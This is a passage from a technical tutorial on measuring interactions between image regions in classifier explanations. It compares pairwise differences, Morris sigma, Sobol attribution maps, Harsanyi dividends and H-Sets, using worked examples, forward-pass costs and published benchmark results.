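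The positions of the peaks are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The coefficient of a set of five blocks is calculated by adding and subtracting 32 scores, so small irregularities accumulate, and there are 56 such sets among eight blocks. If all 256 scores were independent random numbers, the expected totals would be largest for sets of five and six blocks. With 16 blocks, the peak would be at sets of eleven. The observed peaks, at five and ten, are close to these values.

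A nearly additive network could also have such a peak. If each of eight blocks adds 1 point and every score also has a random irregularity with a standard deviation of 0.1, the additive part accounts for 99.5 percent of the variance over all masks. But the expected sum of squared coefficients is larger for sets of five blocks (about 17.9) than for single blocks (about 8.2).

The coefficients are exact and together reproduce the network's full output. But the sum of their squares at each size is not a share of the variance, so it can't be compared with a mean dimension or with sigma²/4. The 256 scores for each photograph are enough to also calculate the variance shares without running the network again.

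## Finding which regions interact

A high sigma shows that a region's effect depends on other regions, but not which ones. To find them, the analyst has to change two regions at a time.

### The pairwise difference

The test takes four runs: both regions visible, only the first visible, only the second visible, and both hidden. Every other region stays in the same state throughout. The analyst combines the four scores as

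pairwise difference = f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00),

where 1 stands for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one. This equals the first region's effect when the second is visible minus its effect when the second is hidden. If neither region alters the other's effect, the result is 0.

| Score | f(11) | f(10) | f(01) | f(00) | Pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
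| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Face network, one eye nearly enough | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4 | −5 |
| Face network, both eyes needed | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | +5 |

AND and OR have the same mu, mu-star and sigma, but their pairwise differences have opposite signs. The pairwise differences of the two face networks also have opposite signs. A positive difference means that each region adds more when the other is visible. A negative difference means that each adds less, either because the regions can replace each other, as in OR, or because one reverses the other's effect, as in exclusive-or. The first region's effects distinguish these two cases. Its effect is 1 in both when the second region is hidden, but when the second region is visible, its effect is 0 for OR and −1 for exclusive-or.

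The pairwise difference also depends on whether the score is a logit or a probability. For the two regions that each add 4 to a logit of −2, it is 0 in logits and −0.64 in probabilities.

One set of four runs covers only one context. To get a general result, the analyst repeats the test with the other regions in new random states and averages the differences. With uniform on/off masks, this average is four times the coefficient of the pair's joint term in the expansion of the score, which connects it to sigma:

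sigma² = sum over all partners of (average pairwise difference)²/4 + the part due to sets of three or more regions.

For an eye in the first face network, the only partner contributes 25/4 = 6.25, which is all of sigma² (2.5²). In a photograph, the analyst can use the formula to calculate how much of a region's sigma² the known partners explain. If they explain only a tenth, either the analyst has missed some partners or the interactions involve larger sets of regions. The square of an average from *n* contexts is too large by the variance of the differences divided by *n*, so the analyst should subtract that amount from the square first.

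### When three or more regions interact

Two regions can interact even when their pairwise difference averages to 0. In the majority vote among three regions, the pairwise difference of the first two is +1 when the third is hidden and −1 when it is visible, so the average is 0.

The remedy, as with mu-star, is to average the absolute differences as well, which gives 1 for the majority vote. If the replacement is fixed and the network has no randomness, a single difference well beyond rounding error proves that the two regions interact.

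To test whether a third region is responsible, the analyst subtracts the pairwise difference with that region hidden from the pairwise difference with it visible. This three-way difference takes eight runs per context. It is −2 for the majority vote and +1 for a score that needs all three regions.

Averaging also dilutes interactions among many regions. If a network raises its score by 1 only when ten regions are all visible, any two of them have a pairwise difference of 1 when the other eight are visible and 0 otherwise. Those eight are all visible in only one context in 256, so a sample of 20 random contexts has a 92 percent chance of missing the interaction.

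### Screening before testing pairs

A seven-by-seven grid of regions has 49 × 48 / 2 = 1,176 pairs. Testing each pair in 20 contexts takes 1,176 × 20 × 4 = 94,080 masked images. If the analyst first narrows the regions to eight, only 28 pairs remain, and testing them takes 2,240 images. Screening with 20 Morris trajectories adds 1,000 images, for a total of 3,240, or about 1/29 of the number needed to test all pairs.

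Sigma, rather than mu-star, is the right measure for this screening, because a region with a large mu-star and a sigma of zero doesn't interact with any other region. Since every term in the formula for sigma² is positive or zero, the size of the average pairwise difference can't be more than twice the sigma of either region. If the analyst drops every region whose true sigma is below 0.1, no pair that includes a dropped region can have an average difference larger than 0.2 in size.

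Pairs can also share images. The analyst starts from one random mask, then changes each of the eight regions singly and each of the 28 pairs together, which takes 37 images per context instead of 112. The pairwise difference is the score of the starting mask, minus the two scores after single changes, plus the score after the double change. The analyst reverses its sign if one region started visible and the other hidden. Twenty contexts take 740 images for the 28 pairs, and only 24,520 even for all 1,176 pairs. However, every pair uses the same 20 starting masks, so one unusual starting score affects all of them.

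With eight regions, the analyst can run all 256 on/off combinations while holding the other 41 regions fixed. This gives every interaction among the eight, from pairs up to all eight together, for that fixed state of the other regions.

To estimate the average pairwise difference without new runs, the analyst sorts a region's saved effects from the screening runs by whether a possible partner was visible, then subtracts the average effect with the partner hidden from the average with it visible. In the worked example with four regions, region 2 had effects of 0, 0, 3 and 3. Sorting them by region 3 gives a difference of 3, while sorting them by region 1 or region 4 gives 0, so region 3 is the partner. Real data are noisier. The standard error of the difference is about 0.45 sigma with 20 trajectories and 0.14 sigma with 200. With 48 possible partners, about two would differ from zero by more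 than two standard errors through chance alone. Sorting is a good way to list candidates, which the analyst can then test with new masks.

Screening can go wrong in several ways:

- The sample may contain none of the contexts in which a region matters, as with the ten interchangeable texture regions from the earlier example.
- A region with a high sigma can have partners with low ones. If one region has an average difference of 1 with each of 16 others, and these are its only interactions, its sigma is 2. Each partner can have a sigma of only 0.5 and may not reach the top eight. Testing the central region against all 48 others avoids this, and takes 98 images per context if the pairs share a starting mask.
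- A poor replacement can fill the list with background squares that interact only because their edges form a pattern.
- An interaction that occurs only in nearly intact photographs may never appear under uniform masks, so it needs contexts in which most regions are visible.

### The Sobol attribution method

Another way to measure joint effects is to estimate Sobol indices for a photograph directly. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, do this as follows:

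1. Divide the photograph into a grid of 11 by 11 cells, which gives 121 regions.
2. Draw two lists of *N* masks, A and B. Each mask gives every cell a strength between 0 and 1. The values come from a Sobol sequence, which covers the range of possible masks more evenly than random draws.
3. For each cell, make another list, C, by copying A but taking that one cell's strengths from B.
4. Apply the masks by fading each cell towards a fixed value such as black, then run the network on the results.
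5. Calculate the variance *V* of the scores from A, and for each cell the two indices

   total index = average of (f(A) − f(C))² / (2*V*)

   first-order index = 1 − average of (f(B) − f(C))² / (2*V*).

6. Enlarge the 121 values smoothly to the size of the photograph to get a map.

Corresponding masks in A and C differ in only one cell, so the difference between their scores is that cell's effect in one context. Squaring and averaging these differences measures the cell's total effect, both alone and through interactions with other cells. Corresponding masks in B and C have only that cell in common. If the cell alone determined the score, f(B) and f(C) would be equal and the first-order index would be 1. If its strength had no influence on the average score, the two scores would be no more alike than those of unrelated masks, so their average squared difference would be 2*V* and the index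 would be 0.

The usual number of forward passes for *d* cells is *N*(*d* + 2). With *d* = 121 and *N* = 32, the value Fel and colleagues use, that is 32 × 123 = 3,936.

A cell that is bright on the total map but dark on the first-order map matters mainly in combination with others. In a photograph of a lynx, for example, Fel and colleagues describe the tips (presumably of the ears) as important only if an eye is visible. The two maps alone would not show that the eye is involved because, like sigma, they don't identify which regions a cell interacts with. The underlying theory also defines an index for every pair of regions, but the method does not estimate these indices.

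### How well the Sobol maps performed

Fel and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by greying out pixels from the most to the least important and recording how quickly the score fell. Lower values in the table are better. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the photograph, needs access to the network's internals. Occlusion, RISE and the Sobol method need only its outputs.

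| Order of removal | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Sobol, first-order | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| Sobol, total | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |

In 2021 this made the total map the best of the methods that needed only the network's outputs, though Integrated Gradients did better on three of the four networks. The total map took 6.4 seconds per image, while RISE took 13.2. These results don't show how the method compares with current ones. Another weakness of the test is that random removal beat occlusion on every network, probably because scattered grey pixels damage a photograph more than compact patches do.

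Fel and colleagues take the gap between the total and first-order maps as evidence that interactions matter, but sampling error could explain much of the gap. For a cell with a total index of 0.02, a rough calculation with 32 independent random masks and bell-shaped scores gives an error of about 0.005 in the total map. In the first-order map, the error that differs from cell to cell is about 0.05, although the first-order index itself can be at most 0.02. The even spread of the Sobol sequence may reduce both errors, but probably not by much with 32 points in so many dimensions. A map dominated by noise would rank pixels almost at random, and on EfficientNet and MobileNetV2 the first-order map did slightly worse than random removal. Computing the first-order map with far more samples would show how much of the gap is real.

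The total map needs fewer samples. On ResNet50V2, its score was 0.151 with 492 passes, 0.123 with 1,968 and 0.121 with 3,936, so the second half of the passes barely improved it.

Squared differences have no sign, so a bright cell may raise or lower the score. Fel and colleagues also tried a signed version, which covers each cell once in the intact photograph and gives its total index the sign of that effect. They counted how often the brightest pixel lay inside the box around the target object. On Pascal VOC, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object, adding the sign raised this success rate from 87.7 to 89.8 percent for VGG16 but lowered it from 89.6 to 86.7 percent for ResNet50. It also worsened the ImageNet results in the table, for example from 0.121 to 0.145 on ResNet50V2. A sign taken from a single covering may not hold in other contexts.

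### Morris and Sobol for the same number of runs

With 121 regions, a Morris trajectory takes 122 passes, so a budget of 3,936 passes allows 32 trajectories. Both methods therefore measure 32 effects per region.

| | Morris with on/off masks | Sobol attribution method |
|---|---|---|
| Effects per region for about 3,936 passes | 32 | 32 |
| Main results | mu, mu-star and sigma, in points of score | first-order and total index, as shares of the variance |
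| Direction of the effect | mu, averaged over contexts | none, or the sign from one covering |
| Joint effects | sigma | total minus first-order index |
| Names the partners | no | no |

For on/off masks, mu and sigma from Morris's method can be converted into first-order and total indices, which gives a much more precise first-order index for the same amount of computation. For example, if the total index is 0.02 and half of it is first-order, 32 effects estimate the first-order index with an error of about 0.004 instead of 0.05.

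The Sobol method is better for graded masks. Curvature in a region's own response raises sigma, but it contributes to both the first-order and total Sobol indices, so the difference between them still measures only interaction. The method needs enough samples for a usable first-order index, and 32 are too few for a grid of 121 cells.

The contexts matter for both methods, as Fel and colleagues found when they applied theirs to film reviews. They removed words instead of fading pixels, and tested the rankings on a language model, BERT, by deleting the top-ranked words. Occlusion, which removes one word from an otherwise complete text, scored 0.531 (lower is better). The better of the two Sobol versions scored 0.598 with masks that removed half of the words on average, but the Sobol method scored 0.527 with masks that removed far fewer. Nearly intact texts were evidently more relevant contexts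 for this test, and the same could be true of some photographs.

### Taylor interactions and Harsanyi dividends

Neither method shows how much a particular set of regions contributes jointly. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, define this joint contribution with a Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of powers and products of its inputs' distances from a baseline. Terms that contain a single input, including its square and higher powers, make up that input's independent effect. Terms that contain several inputs are interactions among exactly those inputs, so the expansion separates interaction from curvature in a single input.

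Nobody could list all of these terms for a real network, but there is no need to. Deng and colleagues prove that the terms for a given set of inputs add up to its Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that the analyst can calculate by masking alone. The dividend of a set is

sum over all subsets of the set of (−1)^(size of the set − size of the subset) × score with only that subset visible.

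For two regions, the dividend is the pairwise difference in a single context, with everything else hidden. For three, it is the three-way difference, again with everything else hidden. In the first face network, each eye has a dividend of 5.5 and the pair has a dividend of −5. Adding these three dividends to the blank score of 4 gives the full score of 10.

Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that scores a scene as a study room:

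score = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book,

where each object is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The book has a dividend of 3, the three objects together have a dividend of 2, and every other set has a dividend of 0. Attribution methods differ in how they distribute these dividends. The columns for mu and sigma are for uniform on/off masks.

| Object | Occlusion in the full scene | Shapley value | Mu | Sigma |
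|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 5 | 3.67 | 3.5 | 0.87 |
| Desk | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Lamp | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Sum | 9 | 5 | 4.5 | |

Occlusion gives the whole joint dividend to each of the three objects, so the values add up to 9, although the full score is 5. The Shapley value splits the dividend equally among them. Mu gives each object a quarter of it, because the other two are both present in a quarter of the contexts. In general, mu gives each member of a set of *s* regions 1/2^(*s*−1) of the set's dividend.

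The example also shows how a dividend differs from an averaged pairwise difference. The desk and the lamp have a dividend of 0 as a pair because they add nothing without the book. Their pairwise difference is 2 when the book is present and 0 when it is absent, so it averages to 1. The averaged difference is better for finding partners because it picks up pairs like this one, while the dividend is better for finding the exact set that produces an effect.

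Dividends can make redundancy look very complicated, even when the scoring rule is simple. If the score is 1 when at least one of ten regions is visible and 0 otherwise, all 1,023 non-empty sets of regions have a dividend of +1 or −1. Each dividend also depends on scores for nearly blank images, which are subject to the problems caused by replacing hidden regions.

Deng and colleagues checked their formulas on small networks trained on handwritten digits. Using only terms with one or two factors, they reproduced the values of seven attribution methods with an average error below 3 percent. This doesn't show that such terms are enough to describe an image classifier, because the networks used smooth sigmoid units instead of ReLU and the baseline was the digit itself with random noise added. A Taylor expansion needs few terms when the input is close to the baseline, but hiding a region of a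 photograph changes the input a lot.

### H-Sets: searching with second derivatives

H-Sets, a method by Mehrotra and colleagues, looks for interacting groups of pixels without testing masks. It uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The second derivative for a pair of pixels measures how the gradient for one changes when the other changes slightly, and it is zero if their effects are additive.

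The method builds five groups by default, one at a time. For each group, it takes an object outline from Segment Anything, an image segmentation program, and starts at the pixel inside it with the highest Integrated Gradients value. It then adds pixels whose second derivative with the starting pixel exceeds 0.5, moves to the strongest of these, and repeats. A group stops growing at 2,000 features for ImageNet and 3,000 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs. ReLU consists of straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero or undefined, and Mehrotra and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation.

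This search can miss interactions in two ways. First, it counts only derivatives above a positive threshold, so it ignores strongly negative ones. For example, it would miss a smooth version of OR, *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₁*z*₂, whose mixed second derivative is −1. Second, the derivatives describe only tiny changes near the intact photograph. When two redundant eyes are both visible, the score may be so flat that the derivative is close to zero. Mehrotra and colleagues recognise this problem and therefore use the Hessian only to detect interactions, not to score them, but the later scoring can't recover an interaction that the search has missed.

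To score a group, the method draws random subsets of its pixels. For each subset, it measures how steeply the output changes as those pixels move from a baseline towards the photograph, and averages the absolute value along the path. It then sums these averages over the subsets. Mehrotra and colleagues describe the result as an estimate based on Harsanyi dividends, but their formula lacks the alternating signs used to calculate those dividends. Two pixels whose effects are additive would get a positive score, although their joint dividend is zero. The score therefore measures a group's total influence, including what each pixel does alone, and can't show whether the pixels are redundant or jointly necessary.

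Mehrotra and colleagues tested the maps on 1,000 correctly classified photographs per dataset. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels and measured how much the output fell, so a larger drop is better. DeepLIFT compares the activations with those for a reference image. It gives one value per pixel and does not search for groups. Archipelago and MoXI use patches larger than a pixel. Archipelago scores a group of patches by showing it in an otherwise blank image, while MoXI builds a group by repeatedly revealing the patch that raises the network's score most.

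| Network (ImageNet) | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

H-Sets beat the other two group methods on all four networks, but DeepLIFT beat H-Sets on VGG16 and DenseNet121. On the bird photographs, H-Sets had the highest values throughout, but Integrated Gradients was only 0.02 to 0.05 behind. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds to map each ImageNet photograph, while Integrated Gradients took less than 0.3 seconds.

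Other experiments in the paper raise doubts about how much the Hessian contributes. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 on MobileNetV3 left the result between 0.37 and 0.41. Mehrotra and colleagues regard this as a sign of robustness, but the result would also be stable if the size of the second derivatives hardly mattered. Starting from random pixels instead of those with high Integrated Gradients values lowered the results much more, such as from 0.65 to 0.50 for VGG16 on the bird photographs, so some of the method's success may come from its choice of starting pixels.

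None of these tests checks whether the pixels in a group really interact. In the experiment that comes closest, Mehrotra and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images in which a planted, irrelevant patch predicted the digit, and H-Sets correctly highlighted the patch. This shows that the method can find a region the network relies on, but not that it can find which other regions interact with that one. An analyst can test a group by splitting it in two and calculating the pairwise difference between the halves in several contexts. If the result is always zero, the halves do not interact, however high the group's score is.

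### Which measure answers which question

The table gives the number of forward passes for a photograph with 49 regions, using 20 trajectories or 20 contexts unless noted otherwise. All counts except those for the Sobol method and H-Sets are based on on/off masks and a fixed replacement.

| Question | Measure | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| How many points does a region move the score on average? | mu-star | 1,000 |
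| Does it raise or lower the score on average? | mu | the same runs |
| Does its effect depend on other regions? | sigma | the same runs |
| How much of the variance involves it, alone and jointly? | first-order and total index, from mu and sigma | the same runs |
| How much with graded masks? | Sobol attribution method | 51 per sample |
| Which regions might be its partners? | saved effects, sorted by the state of each other region | none, but 200 trajectories are better |
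| Which regions are its partners? | average and average absolute pairwise difference with each of the 48 others | 1,960 |
| Are two regions redundant or needed together? | sign of the pairwise difference, with the separate effects | 80 |
| Does a third region change how two others interact? | three-way difference | 160 |
| What does a set add jointly to a blank image? | Harsanyi dividend | 8 for three regions, 1,024 for ten |
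| How can the whole score be divided among the regions? | Shapley value | 1,000 |
| Which groups of single pixels are worth testing? | H-Sets, if gradients are available | uses gradients instead of masks |

For most photographs, it makes sense to run the trajectories first, pick the regions with the highest sigmas, sort their saved effects to find likely partners, and then confirm those pairs in new contexts. The search can stop if the confirmed pairs explain most of sigma². If they explain little of it, one can then test sets of three, or merge neighbouring regions and measure sigma again.
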